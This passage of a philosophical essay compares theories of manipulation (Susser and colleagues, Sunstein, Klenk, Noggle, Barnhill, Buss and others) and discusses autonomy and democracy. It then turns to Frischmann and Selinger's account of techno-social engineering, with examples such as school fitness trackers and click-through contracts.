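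Their appeal to what people ought to be able to assume relies on a moral judgement. This weakens their complaint that the word "sufficiently" makes Sunstein's verdict on tricking a kidnapper depend on a judgement of the same kind, about whether the trick is justified. If the kidnapper is not entitled to expect honesty, one could argue that tricking him is not hidden influence either.

Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), thinks we can define manipulation first and then ask whether it is wrong, so calling an act manipulative does not already condemn it. He allows that a doctor might rightly manipulate a patient to protect her health. Yet he says his preferred definitions contain "something like an account" of why manipulation is presumptively wrong. They therefore include a value judgement about how much reflection people are normally owed, but leave open whether a particular trick is justified.

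A more serious difficulty is that Sunstein's definition depends almost entirely on the word "sufficiently". Klenk points out that people often have good reason to feel or act without reflecting, and that influences which don't aim at reflection need not be manipulative. A passer-by who shouts "Duck!" when a brick is falling engages almost no deliberation. Sunstein can plausibly reply that almost none is sufficient in that case, but applying the definition then requires knowing how much reflection each situation calls for, which the definition doesn't specify.

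### Careless influence

Klenk proposes to look at what the influencer fails to care about. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if two conditions hold:

1. The influencer aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method.
2. The influencer disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Under the second condition, an influencer can care about a person's reasons and still be manipulative if he doesn't care whether his method reveals them. For example, a car salesman may know that a car would suit a buyer very well, and may even be glad of it. He still acts manipulatively if he appeals to her pride because that closes the sale, and would have done so whether or not it helped her see why the car suits her.

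On Klenk's account, manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. The colleague who openly offers his rival drinks is still manipulating him, because he doesn't care whether he is showing him any reason to drink. Hidden influence isn't always manipulative either, since a patient may not notice the influence of a nurse who is not manipulating anyone. Klenk thinks hidden influence seems so typical of manipulation because careless influencers often leave people unaware of how they are being influenced. But he puts the fault in the influencer's lack of care, so it remains even when the target notices the influence.

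Klenk also objects to the hidden-influence account on practical grounds. If manipulation disappears once people notice it, governments may prefer to educate the public, which is easier than restraining firms. This objection is overstated, because the account equally supports demanding that firms stop hiding their influence. But Klenk is right that making the public warier does not improve a firm's conduct.

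On this account, whether a digital feature is manipulative depends on why its designers chose it. Klenk's example is the meditation app Headspace, which sends users messages called "Mindful Moments". Would the designers have chosen these messages even if they revealed no reasons to be mindful? If so, perhaps because the designers wanted people to open the app more often, the messages are manipulative. (Klenk's paper says that the answer "no" would make them manipulative, but his definition requires "yes".) If the designers chose them because they help users see a reason to meditate, the same messages would not be manipulative.

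If a company admitted that it sent the messages to increase use of its app, it would no longer be hiding anything. Susser and colleagues would then have no grounds for calling the messages manipulative, but on Klenk's view the admission would make no difference.

### An open advertiser and a covert helper

An influence can be careless about people's reasons without being hidden. Suppose a drinks company puts up a poster of friends laughing on a beach. Everyone knows the poster is there to sell the drink. The company chose the picture because it sold the most bottles in a trial, without asking whether it gives anyone a reason to buy the drink.

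Klenk accepts that, on his account, the company acts manipulatively. He also concedes that a great many sales count as manipulation, as does much of what parents do with small children. This doesn't trouble him because he uses "manipulation" as a neutral word and thinks that manipulation is often permissible. But then calling something manipulative no longer implies that anything is wrong with it. A regulator who wanted to stop advertisers from timing messages to a teenager's unhappiness, but allow beach posters, would need a further test. One obvious candidate is whether the advertiser hides what it is doing.

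The definition may also be too narrow to include a case that Klenk himself counts as manipulation. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who cares nothing about the environment but wins an election by giving voters good arguments for protecting it. Good arguments usually win votes by showing voters reasons, so a politician who relies on them can hardly be indifferent to whether voters see those reasons. The definition would include this politician only if avoiding manipulation required caring about revealing reasons for the other person's sake, and the two conditions above do not require this.

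In the second case, a woman learns that her brother is about to take out a ruinous loan. He no longer listens to her about money, so she asks a friend who works at a bank to explain to her brother over dinner how such loans work. She chooses this friend because he explains things clearly, and she asks him not to mention her. Her brother understands the explanation, checks the figures and decides not to sign.

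She deliberately hid her influence on her brother, so under the Georgetown definition she manipulated him. On Klenk's account she didn't, because she took care to choose a method that would show him his reasons. Klenk's verdict is more plausible because the reasons are good, and her brother understands them and tested them himself.

But suppose he had told her to stay out of his finances. He would have a fair complaint, because he had decided whose help to accept and she had secretly got round his decision. He would have this complaint however carefully she chose her method, so Klenk's definition cannot account for it. Hiddenness can matter in itself, even if it isn't what makes every case of manipulation manipulative.

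### Leading people astray

Noggle's 1996 account explains open and hidden manipulation in the same way. He compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person believes there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from these settings.

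Manipulation does not require secrecy. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel wants Chinese food and Gretel wants Lebanese. They have agreed to take turns, and it is Gretel's turn to choose, but Hansel sulks. He tells her nothing false, and she already knows what he wants, but he is trying to make his preference count for more than it should.

The account also allows people to appeal to emotion without manipulating anyone. Noggle thinks a speaker may describe starving children vividly to make a listener feel as sad as the speaker believes the facts warrant. By the same reasoning, officials who put frightening pictures on cigarette packets do not manipulate smokers if they believe smoking warrants that much fear.

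Noggle judges manipulation by the influencer's own view of the ideal settings. This makes manipulation parallel to lying, since a liar says what he himself believes to be false, and it means that influencers can always know whether they are acting manipulatively. It also has the surprising result that an advertiser who sincerely believes an extravagant advertisement does not manipulate anyone. Neither does a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear, though Noggle thinks the racist may be doing something worse.

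By the same rule, Mike's guilt trip is not manipulation on Noggle's 1996 account, because Mike thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty. So even critics of the view that manipulation must be hidden disagree about one of the best-known cases of open manipulation.

Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but amends it. She holds that a manipulator makes the target fall short of the ideals "in ways typically not in her self-interest", or likely not in her interest in the circumstances. Susser and colleagues read her as replacing the influencer's opinion with what is objectively good for the target. On this reading, Mike's sincerity doesn't excuse him if the guilt is excessive and Janice gives up a trip that would have been good for her. The amendment makes it harder to object to people who mislead others for their own good, although the word "typically" means some of these cases could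 still count as manipulation.

Klenk's main criticism of Noggle is that manipulators seldom want anyone to have a faulty belief or desire. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level wants pupils to eat salad, and if they choose it for poor reasons, that is a side effect. Klenk also describes a bad cook who tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." If he means it, her belief is true and her alarm is appropriate, so it is hard to identify a faulty belief, desire or emotion that he has caused.

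### The books of 2025

Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) offers a broader theory that covers nagging and emotional blackmail as well as gaslighting and misdirection. According to his own Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Noggle now holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty mental state, such as a false belief. In pressure, it is akrasia, in which the target gives in against her better judgement.

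This explains the recovering alcoholic very well. It is less convincing about a father who buys his daughter a phone after a week of nagging. He may have judged, correctly, that a quiet house was worth the money, and so made no mistake, yet most people would still say that she manipulated him. Noggle could reply that she only made refusing more unpleasant, which isn't manipulation, but his theory would then fail to cover some of the ordinary cases it was meant to explain. His encyclopedia entry leaves open whether the claim about akrasia will convince people.

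Cohen (2025) abandons a strict definition of manipulation. As the encyclopedia describes his theory, influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble clear cases. Relevant features include a lack of transparency, exploiting vulnerabilities, and having effects the target does not want, but none of them is necessary. The theory fits how people use the word and explains why secrecy seems so important even though it is not always present. However, it gives people who write rules no sharp line between manipulation and other influence.

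Sunstein's book is also cautious. He doubts that one definition can cover every case of manipulation, and he offers two. His opening test cases include the cigarette warnings and a father who urges his adult child to visit by saying, "After all, I'm your father". In a summary of the book, *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, Sunstein describes manipulation as "trickery that prevents people from exercising their capacity for deliberation", but he also includes peer pressure. Peer pressure does not fit that description easily, since people who give in to it often know what is happening.

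Manipulation in the ordinary sense, then, does not have to be hidden. Susser and colleagues can still use the word as a technical term for influence that the target has no chance to take into account, and the example of the brother with the loan shows that such influence can be a distinct wrong. But they cannot infer from their definition that open pressure leaves a person's autonomy intact. The rival may have damaged the recovering alcoholic's control over her own life as badly as any liar could have.

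The table applies five of the definitions to the cases above. Many of the verdicts are inferences from the definitions, since the sources do not discuss every case.

| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence (Georgetown paper) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Careless influence (Klenk) | Away from the influencer's ideals (Noggle, 1996) | Away from ideals and against the target's interest (Barnhill) |
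|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike's guilt trip | No | Probably | Yes | No, he thinks the guilt is fitting | Yes |
| Openly tempting a recovering alcoholic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frightening cigarette warnings | No | Arguable | Depends on why officials chose them | No, if officials think the fear is fitting | No, if quitting is good for the smoker |
| The beach poster | No | Perhaps slightly | Yes | Only if the company thinks it misleads | Only if it misleads people against their interest |
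| Secretly arranging good advice about a loan | Yes | No | No | No | No |

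## How manipulation undermines a person's own reasons

Hidden influence may be only one kind of manipulation, but it is the kind that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum object to, and they still have to say what it costs people. The girl has a face cream that works, and the brother has stayed out of a ruinous loan. On the view of Susser and colleagues, people in their position have nevertheless lost part of the authorship of what they did. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

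1. A person is part author of her actions because she treats her own reasons for acting as authoritative, meaning that they settle what she does.
2. If she knows that someone is influencing her, she can weigh that fact among her reasons.
3. She cannot weigh an influence that is hidden from her.
4. When an influence that she cannot weigh helps to settle what she does, her own reasons no longer have full authority over it.
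5. Hidden influence therefore takes away part of her authorship.

Manipulation takes away only part of a person's autonomy because manipulators usually influence a decision that the target is still making, and rarely take it over completely.

Premise 2 fits many everyday cases. A man who knows that the shop assistant works on commission can discount her praise of a coat, and if he buys it anyway, he can say why. The recovering alcoholic knew what her rival was doing, and knowing didn't help her, but her case only suggests that some open influence also takes away authorship.

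Premise 4 is the doubtful one. The shopper who spends more on a sunny day can't weigh the sunshine either, yet Susser and colleagues don't think good weather makes her less autonomous. They write that autonomy "is not the absence of influence", and that an autonomous person knows that many things condition her decisions and still treats her own reasons as authoritative. If she can do that with the sunshine, she may also be able to do it with a hidden advertiser.

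The best explanation of how an advertiser's hidden influence on a decision differs from the sun's is that only the advertiser acts for reasons. Similarly, a printer who carelessly drops a few lines from a novel and an editor who secretly rewrites it both change what the novelist wrote, but only the editor becomes a second author. On this reading, the target of hidden influence may think as well as usual, but she has still lost something because someone else has taken a share in a decision that was hers.

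The 2019 papers also claim that hidden influence impairs people's ability to think and choose. We need evidence to show that a particular practice does this, whereas hidden influence gives a person's decision a second author whenever it works.

### Ends not chosen and reasons not endorsed

Susser and colleagues explain how manipulation damages autonomy in terms of autonomy's two conditions, competency and authenticity. A design undermines competency when it interferes with deliberation. A countdown clock on a shopping site hurries the buyer. An advertisement that appears while she is chatting with friends divides her attention between the conversation and the purchase. If a site makes the advertisement look like a news story, she reads it as news and needs unusual vigilance to notice the mistake and start again.

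These examples show interference with deliberation on one occasion rather than the loss of the capacity to deliberate. A student who can't concentrate because of building work next door still has the ability to concentrate. Showing that online manipulation damages the capacity itself would require evidence that the effects last or that the interference hardly ever stops.

Manipulation undermines authenticity because people cannot endorse a motive they don't know they have. Susser and colleagues say that manipulation can lead people to pursue ends they haven't chosen and to act for reasons that aren't their own. Someone who goes online to read the news and ends up buying a pair of boots may have served only the shop's ends. The girl with the face cream did pursue an end of her own, clear skin. But she was also moved at that moment partly by shame about a photograph, which she might not accept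 as a reason to buy anything.

The brother turned down the loan to stay solvent, which was his own goal and a reason he would give to anyone. If manipulation harms people only by making them pursue ends that aren't theirs, for reasons they don't endorse, then his sister did not harm him. The word "can" allows for cases like his. But Susser and colleagues also say that manipulation *always* carries a harm, so they need to identify one that applies even to him.

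### Manipulating people for their own good

Susser and colleagues look for the harm of manipulation in the process of deciding. Suppose a well-meaning manipulator subtly gets a man to eat better, exercise and work hard. The man is healthier and perhaps richer, but they say the manipulator has harmed him by making him "opaque to himself". They compare him to someone who has fought a bad habit all his life and one day finds it gone. That person would be glad, but he might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed him.

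The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because puzzlement is a poor sign of manipulation. The man would be just as puzzled if a change in his brain chemistry had ended the habit, and he might never feel puzzled if his manipulator were skilful enough. People often don't know why they change, and this is often harmless, as when they stop liking a song. If the man found out about the manipulation, his grounds for complaint would be that somebody had been managing him.

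Susser and colleagues use the same idea to answer another objection, which concerns targets who would have made the same choice anyway. Some definitions of manipulation seem to exclude this case. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do what they were "not initially inclined to do". Susser and colleagues accept that it is counterintuitive to speak of manipulation when the outcome would have been the same, but they hold that people want to make their choices for themselves and would feel estranged from a choice if they learned that someone had secretly driven them to it.

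The philosopher T. M. Scanlon wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment, pick the pictures for its walls and write his own lectures, even though a decorator, an art expert or a talented graduate student might do it better. He wants these things to reflect his own taste and imagination. He feels this even more strongly about his career and how he lives.

Scanlon's example shows that people can value choosing apart from what they get by it. But his decorator would choose for him, so we also need a case in which hidden influence undermines a choice that the person still makes. Suppose a furniture shop learns that Scanlon worries about what his colleagues think of his apartment, and arranges its display to play on that worry. He buys a green sofa, which he would have bought anyway because he likes green. If the display had no effect on him, the choice was entirely his, and the shop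 only tried to manipulate him. If the worry did move him, the sofa doesn't express his taste in the way he wanted, even though his taste would have led him to the same one.

The reply to the same-choice objection therefore works only where the influence affected how the person decided. Scanlon's remarks also suggest that the size of the harm depends on the decision. The harm may be considerable when someone secretly steers a person's choice of career. It is small when an advertisement manipulates someone into buying a jar of face cream, so the case for treating such advertising as serious has to rest on how often it happens or how young its targets are.

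### How a harm can fail to be a wrong

A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that manipulation need not always be wrong, even if it always does some harm. Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and the only way Irving, an FBI interrogator, can get her to reveal its location is to manipulate her. Hardly anyone thinks he should refuse.

Manipulation may be *pro tanto* wrong, which means that there is always some moral reason against it, though stronger reasons can outweigh it. Irving should then use an honest method if he has one that works as well. Or manipulation may be only *prima facie* wrong, which means that we presume it is wrong, but the presumption can fail completely. If it fails in Irving's case, he has no reason even to look for an honest method. Susser and colleagues are committed to something like the *pro tanto* view, because they hold that manipulation always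 does some harm, and that harm always counts against it.

The claim that manipulation always harms a person's autonomy is probably too strong. A poker player who bluffs intentionally hides an influence on her opponent's decision and exploits his fear of losing. She has not harmed his autonomy in any way he could complain of, since he agreed to play poker. The philosopher Marcia Baron combines the two views, and her version handles both cases. Some manipulation is not wrong, and where it is wrong, other considerations may still outweigh the wrong. To fit this, the claim about harm would have to be limited to people who haven't agreed to this kind of influence.

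### Manipulated and still autonomous

*Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) answered Susser and colleagues in the same journal less than six months later. Michael Klenk is the philosopher who defines manipulation as careless influence, and Jeff Hancock studies communication at Stanford University. They accept that online technologies influence people and mostly leave aside whether the influence is manipulative. They question the inference that manipulative influence therefore undermines autonomy.

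Klenk and Hancock think that Susser and colleagues treat manipulation as involving a loss of autonomy by definition, just as being a bachelor involves being unmarried. They think the link is more like the one between bottles and plastic. Most bottles may be plastic, but one has to look at a given bottle to know. Similarly, even if manipulation often undermines autonomy, one has to examine a particular case to know whether it did.

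To show this, they describe a person who is both manipulated and autonomous. Johannes, who values autonomy above everything, builds an app called Breakthrough to free its users from social convention. It reminds them of their goals, points out where other people's expectations may have shaped those goals, and prompts them to reconsider. It relies on the users' own motives and on what its algorithm counts as good reasons. Cordula, an avid user, eventually stops seeing several old friends because the friendships now seem merely conventional, and she trains for a triathlon. She had not expected the app to change her life so much, but she is happy with the result.

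Klenk and Hancock test Cordula against two accounts of autonomy. John Christman's account requires her to be able to evaluate her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires and adjust them accordingly. An account from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza requires her to be able to respond to a wide range of reasons for and against what she does. For example, someone considering a demanding career is drawn both to its rewards and to time with her family. Cordula meets both requirements, but the app still seems to have an "overpowering and illegitimate influence" on her, so Klenk and Hancock conclude that it manipulates her.

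The case fails as an objection to the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because Breakthrough does what it promises and Cordula knows what it is for. Susser and colleagues could say that she is autonomous and that nobody has manipulated her. Even people who don't think manipulation has to be hidden may doubt that Breakthrough does anything worse to her than a demanding coach would. Klenk and Hancock also misread one passage. They treat a failure to make people "slow down" and reflect as part of Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, but the phrase comes from a remark praising nutrition labels.

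Still, their conclusion holds even though their example is weak. We can replace Cordula with the brother, whose sister did hide what she was doing, and who meets the conditions of both accounts of autonomy as well as anyone does. Klenk and Hancock also give a more general argument. Whenever a person endorses an action, we can ask how she came to endorse it, then whether those grounds were her own, and so on without end. A manipulator could have influenced her at any stage. If autonomy required every stage to be free of manipulation, nobody would be autonomous.

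Proving that someone was manipulated does not by itself prove that they lost autonomy, at least if autonomy means competent deliberation and endorsement. Klenk and Hancock therefore call for better concepts and for empirical research into what makes people feel that technology has compromised their autonomy. This research would be useful, but feelings are a poor guide to whether autonomy has been lost. A person under a well-hidden influence feels as free as ever, while someone who has just read an article about tracking may feel controlled by a harmless weather app. It would be better to test whether people can say afterwards what influenced their choice, and whether they would stand by it once they knew.

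A choice that looks foolish doesn't prove that someone was manipulated. A family that buys an expensive television on credit may have been tricked, or it may value television more than the observer does. When the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller called many sales practices manipulative, Sarah Skwire suspected them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

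### Sarah Buss on seduction

Susser and colleagues borrow a phrase from the philosopher Sarah Buss, about interfering with the activity of "making up one's own mind", but Buss had already argued in 2005 against linking manipulation to autonomy. When people are obliged not to manipulate or deceive one another, she wrote, the obligation has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

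Buss argues that manipulators usually rely on their targets' ability to choose rather than taking it away, since the plan works only if the target makes up her mind in the way they hope. She thinks that someone who still makes her own choice is still governing herself. She also denies that an autonomous person would reject all such influence. Manipulation and deception are everywhere in human life, and she considers them "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romantic love, which people often encourage in each other by means that we could fairly call manipulative.

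Suppose a man finds out which concert a woman is going to, turns up as if by chance, and hides how nervous he is. She enjoys the evening and begins to fall in love. He has influenced her covertly, but if he is sincere, few people would say that he has damaged her self-government. Now suppose he does the same things to win a bet. She reasons in the same way, with the same information, but he has wronged her badly because his attitude towards her is different. The title of Buss's paper, *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons*, suggests that she locates the wrong in a failure to respect the person, which is different from a failure to value the person's autonomy.

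A defender of the autonomy view can answer the first step. If someone lies to me about which train goes to Leeds, I still choose a train, but I don't get to Leeds. The lie leaves me with less control over whether I achieve my own ends, and it is natural to call that a loss of autonomy. This answer covers deception, but not planted articles that are true or an advertisement that is merely well timed.

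The defender could answer the second step by saying that the manipulation autonomous people would consent to, as in courtship, isn't the wrongful kind. *Sexual liberalism and seduction*, however, argues on grounds of autonomy that some seduction is always prima facie immoral, even without force, fraud or desperate circumstances. Greenspan, who ties the wrong of manipulation partly to the terms of the relationship in which it happens, thinks autonomy is a less central concern in small-scale personal relationships. If she is right, Buss's best example, courtship, may tell us little about firms, which don't have that kind of relationship with their customers.

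The philosopher Sophie Gibert moves still further from autonomy. In the abstract of a 2023 paper (reprinted on the German website Soziopolis), she says that what makes manipulation wrong involves rights against other people's interference, rather than rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. This fits the version of the loan case in which the brother has told his sister to stay out of his finances. She doesn't impair his thinking, but she interferes in something he had a right to keep her out of. The difficulty for Gibert is to identify such a right in every case of wrongful manipulation without inventing one for the purpose.

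### When the target later approves

If what matters is whether people would accept the influence, the authenticity condition also has a problem, because it requires only that a person *could* endorse her motives on reflection. Suppose the man whom someone secretly steered into exercising finds out and is grateful. He now endorses both his motives and the influence behind them, and it seems that nobody has harmed him.

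Someone may approve of her desire for a fizzy drink even if an advertiser secretly planted it. The philosopher Roger Crisp argued in 1987 that such a desire always conflicts with another strong desire that most people have, not to be manipulated without their knowledge. Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, thinks that this argument treats too many influences as undermining autonomy. He describes Samantha, who has tried everything to stop smoking and goes to a hypnotist, not caring what method he uses. If he succeeds by using one of her unconscious fears, it would be odd to say that he has undermined her autonomy.

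Aylsworth prefers a historical test, which he takes from Christman. A desire is autonomous if three things hold:

1. The person did not resist the way the desire developed, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance.
3. Her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The test concerns how a person came to have a desire, so it is not enough that she likes having it now. Aylsworth applies it to two people who get their news from social media. Maya's sites play on her unconscious fears, and she buys things she doesn't need. She can give reasons for each purchase, but fear moved her to buy, and she would have resisted if she had seen what was going on. Ricardo has told his favourite site that he wants to read a wider range of opinion. When he fails to do so, the site shows him advertisements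 that subtly associate wide reading with sex appeal, which he unconsciously craves. He starts reading more widely and says that he enjoys it. Aylsworth thinks that Ricardo might accept this process if he learned of it, in which case the desire is his own.

The historical test settles most commercial cases, because people rarely approve of a stranger planting desires in them for profit. Aylsworth doubts that young children can reflect in the way the test requires. If they can't, their approval doesn't show that an advertiser respected their autonomy. Fourteen-year-olds, like the girl with the face cream, fall somewhere between young children and adults in this ability.

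The influence might also produce the approval. Richard Lippke argued in 1989 that advertising encourages uncritical acceptance of the consumer way of life as a whole, and that a person who has absorbed it will naturally approve of the particular desires it gives her. The second condition is meant to exclude such cases, but it is hard to apply because we would have to know which of her standards she held independently, and that brings back Klenk and Hancock's regress.

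A person who does not resist manipulation has not necessarily accepted it. Jongepier and Klenk, who edited the 2022 collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, observe there that people who learn of manipulation by another person tend to feel disappointed or angry, whereas online manipulation typically leaves them confused, powerless or merely tired of yet another scandal. Tired people do not resist, and if we counted that as acceptance, the practices that had worn people down most would pass the test most easily. Acceptance has to mean that a person would let the process go ahead even if she could easily stop it.

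Even real approval may not settle the matter. The man who laughs and says he is grateful may be forgiving his manipulator, which implies that there was something to forgive. Unlike Samantha, who agreed to hypnosis beforehand, he agreed to nothing, and his manipulator gambled that he would take it well. In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett starts from actions that meet all the usual tests of freedom, including endorsement, and argues that we can't understand what is wrong with indoctrination without a further kind of freedom, which he calls "social autonomy". Other contributors to Jongepier and Klenk's collection write about domination, mental integrity and meaning in life, none of which depends only on what the target would endorse.

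The editors don't expect a single answer. In their own chapter, they point out that if no one feature is common to all manipulation, there can't be one moral reason against all of it. They mention Allen Wood's example of a politician whom we might well applaud for silencing a heckler by skilful manipulation when he could have called security.

On balance, later approval removes much of the harm if the person accepts the method as well as the result, but it does not show that the manipulator was entitled to go ahead. This is easier to understand if part of the harm is that someone else helped shape her motives without her permission than if all of it lies in her relation to those motives.

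### People as means

Immanuel Kant's ethics can help explain why it matters that a manipulator partly determines another person's choices. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means. In a footnote, Susser and colleagues restate their argument in his terms, saying that a manipulator treats people as things that have a price and no dignity. They add that people who are constantly used like this may come to see themselves differently, and they cite the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who asks what becomes of our self-respect if others manipulate so many of our choices, even for our own good.

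Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator sees reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad one as readily as a good one if it works. Massimo Renzo, in a 2025 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, explains how a manipulator can use a person who is still thinking for herself. He needs her ability to respond to reasons, and he uses it for his own ends. Renzo extends this to benevolent manipulation. Someone who secretly helps me reach my goal has made my success his project, but he hasn't left me free to decide whether and how to pursue that goal.

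This addition explains why sunshine is no threat to authorship, since the sun isn't using anyone. It incorporates Buss's point that manipulation leaves people able to choose, and even makes that part of the objection to manipulation. It also doesn't depend on measuring anyone's capacity to deliberate, so Klenk and Hancock's demand for evidence has less force against it. But it doesn't single out hidden influence, since the rival who openly tempts an alcoholic also uses her, and a gunman uses his victim. Its implications for people who mean well and give good reasons are also uncertain. Aylsworth suggests that Ricardo's site may not treat him merely as a means, because it respects an end that he set for himself.

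*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a second objection to manipulation, besides the Kantian one. People usually know their own situation best, and manipulators replace their choices with those of outsiders who know less. This is a good reason to distrust a busybody, but a weaker objection to a company that has years of data about a user's habits. The greater concern with such a company is that its goals differ from the user's.

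### From one voter to an electorate

Susser and colleagues extend their argument from personal autonomy to democracy. Autonomy, they write in the shorter paper, is "writ small what democracy is writ large", the capacity for self-government. They say we value democratic institutions only because we believe individuals can make meaningfully independent decisions, which those institutions register. If hidden influence drives people's decisions, an election doesn't register independent ones. In the longer paper, they add that a few companies control most of the tools, so online manipulation also worsens existing inequalities of power.

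The word "only" is too strong. People also value elections because they give each citizen an equal say and allow a country to replace its government without violence, and both reasons hold even if many voters are easily led. The comparison between a person and a state is also loose. Campaigns on opposite sides may manipulate thousands of voters and cancel each other out, leaving the result unchanged even though each of those voters has a complaint. A government can also damage democracy without affecting anyone's reasoning, for instance by closing polling stations.

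Manipulating voters gives people who were not manipulated grounds for complaint. If an advertiser manipulates a girl into buying face cream, this mostly concerns the two of them. If a campaign manipulates enough voters to change an election result, it affects everyone who has to live under the new government, including people who never saw the campaign's advertisements and people who saw through them. Those people have lost none of their autonomy in Susser and colleagues' sense, but they can still object that somebody secretly interfered with a decision they were all supposed to make together. Telling them that each manipulated voter was later pleased with her vote would not answer that objection.

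## Frischmann and Selinger on environments that shape people

In every case so far, a friend, an advertiser, a political campaign or someone else has planned to influence another person's decision. Frischmann and Selinger think that people can lose control of their lives without any such plan, because of the environment in which they make all their decisions. They chose the term "techno-social engineering" over words like "influence" or "manipulation" because engineers design tools to achieve ends, and because "engineering" invites a comparison between designing an environment and designing the people who live in it.

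Another reason Frischmann avoided the word "manipulation" is that it usually implies covert methods and ulterior motives, but an environment that openly shapes people's beliefs and preferences can still make them more robotic. He also thinks that talk of manipulation draws attention to procedure, so critics tend to ask only whether people consented and could opt out, not what the practice does to them.

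Frischmann and Selinger accept that every civilisation engineers its members, and that a novelist who makes readers cry is doing it too, so calling something techno-social engineering is not in itself a criticism. They worry about the scale. A factory shaped its workers during their shift, whereas networked sensors can adjust to each person continuously, at home as well as at work.

### The Fitbit and the exercise journal

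In 2016 the press reported that Oral Roberts University, in Oklahoma, required students in its physical education classes to buy and wear a Fitbit, a health tracker. The device counted their steps and checked that they spent 150 minutes a week with a raised heart rate. This activity counted for up to 20 per cent of the grade, and students had to take physical education every semester. The university had previously required them to record their exercise by hand. A representative of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, saw no privacy problem as long as the device did not record students' locations. On that view, the Fitbit only collected the same information more efficiently.

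Frischmann and Selinger disagree, because keeping a journal requires things of a student that wearing a sensor does not. She has to remember what she did and decide how to report it. If she jogged for 21 minutes, she can write 21, round it down to 20, or claim 30. They admit that this tempts students to cheat, but they value the practice it gives them in deciding how to present themselves to others. One author's child had to list everything she ate in a day for a school assignment. She left out a dessert because she thought it would misrepresent her usual diet, a judgement she could not have made if a sensor had recorded her food.

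This shows what a journal makes possible, but not how students use it. A bored student can invent a week of exercise entries on Sunday night without reflecting, while another may study her Fitbit data with curiosity. Frischmann and Selinger point to research in which students who took lecture notes by hand understood concepts better than those who typed, but summarising a lecture takes far more thought than writing "jogged, 20 minutes". Their compromise is to have students wear the device and also write about the data, including what the data leave out. If that would work, the harm comes from dropping the writing rather than from adding the sensor.

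Frischmann and Selinger also worry that students who wear a tracker throughout their degree may get used to it and be more willing to accept one from an insurer or an employer. They call this kind of gradual expansion "surveillance creep" and acknowledge that their guess about the students needs testing. The journal complicates that guess, because keeping it had already accustomed students to reporting on their bodies to an authority in return for marks. With the Fitbit, outside companies may also receive the data, and students no longer decide what the record contains.

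### How small steps add up

Frischmann encountered a similar programme when his son, then in first grade, came home delighted that his school had picked him to wear an activity watch. According to a letter about the programme, a $1.5 million grant had paid for it, and the children were asked to keep the watch on for just over a week, even in bed and in the shower. The letter did not mention a way to opt out. By Frischmann's account, friends whose children had also been chosen saw nothing wrong, and officials became uneasy only when he called the programme "child surveillance". Even then, they seemed to think better disclosure and consent would solve the problem. He was more concerned that a generation of children would learn to accept a device that monitors them day and night.

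He then imagines what the school board might propose a few years later. The watches have worked well, so the board wants to add a sensor that measures attention by monitoring brain activity. At first only some older pupils who already wear watches will get it, and within two years everyone will. Next, the school could map each child's brain activity and tailor lessons to the map. Each proposal has benefits and is easier to accept because of the one before.

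This is a slippery slope argument, and the economist Richard Thaler has mocked such arguments against nudges as "nudgephobia". He thinks we should judge each proposal on its merits. Frischmann and Selinger reply that a slippery slope argument is respectable if it identifies a plausible mechanism that leads from one step to the next. Their example is satellite navigation. Drivers accepted it because it helped them find their way, and it made constant location tracking seem normal. People then accepted phone apps that share their location with friends, which they would probably have resisted before satellite navigation.

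Thaler could accept the mechanism and keep his advice, since a school board can consider the effect on later choices when it weighs the merits of the first watch. The dispute is then whether boards do this in practice. Frischmann's school board did not, although one district is little evidence.

Frischmann and Selinger compare the process to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding sheep to a shared pasture, but together they ruin it. They call their version "humanity's techno-social dilemma". The comparison is imperfect, because a herder's extra sheep leaves less grass for the others, whereas someone who forgets how to read a map mostly harms herself.

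Frischmann and Selinger's argument works better where one person's convenience makes it harder for others to refuse. Max Pfeiffer, a researcher in Hanover, steered students through a park by stimulating a muscle in their legs with an electric current. Once they no longer had to find their own way, most of them wanted to check their email. Frischmann and Selinger think employers would soon expect commuters to work in any spare time that such devices or self-driving cars gave them. A commuter who would rather look out of the window would then face pressure to work because of choices that other people had made.

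### Clicking "I agree"

Their most detailed example is the online contract. Someone who wants to use an app sees a button marked "I agree" and a link to pages of legal terms. She can't negotiate the terms and probably wouldn't understand them, so reading them would waste her time. Frischmann cites a 2014 study by Yannis Bakos and colleagues, who found that only one or two in every thousand retail software shoppers opened the licence agreement. The same design has spread from websites to phones and televisions. A smart television may have a microphone in the living room, but an owner who opens its privacy policy sees that it is 50 pages long and closes it.

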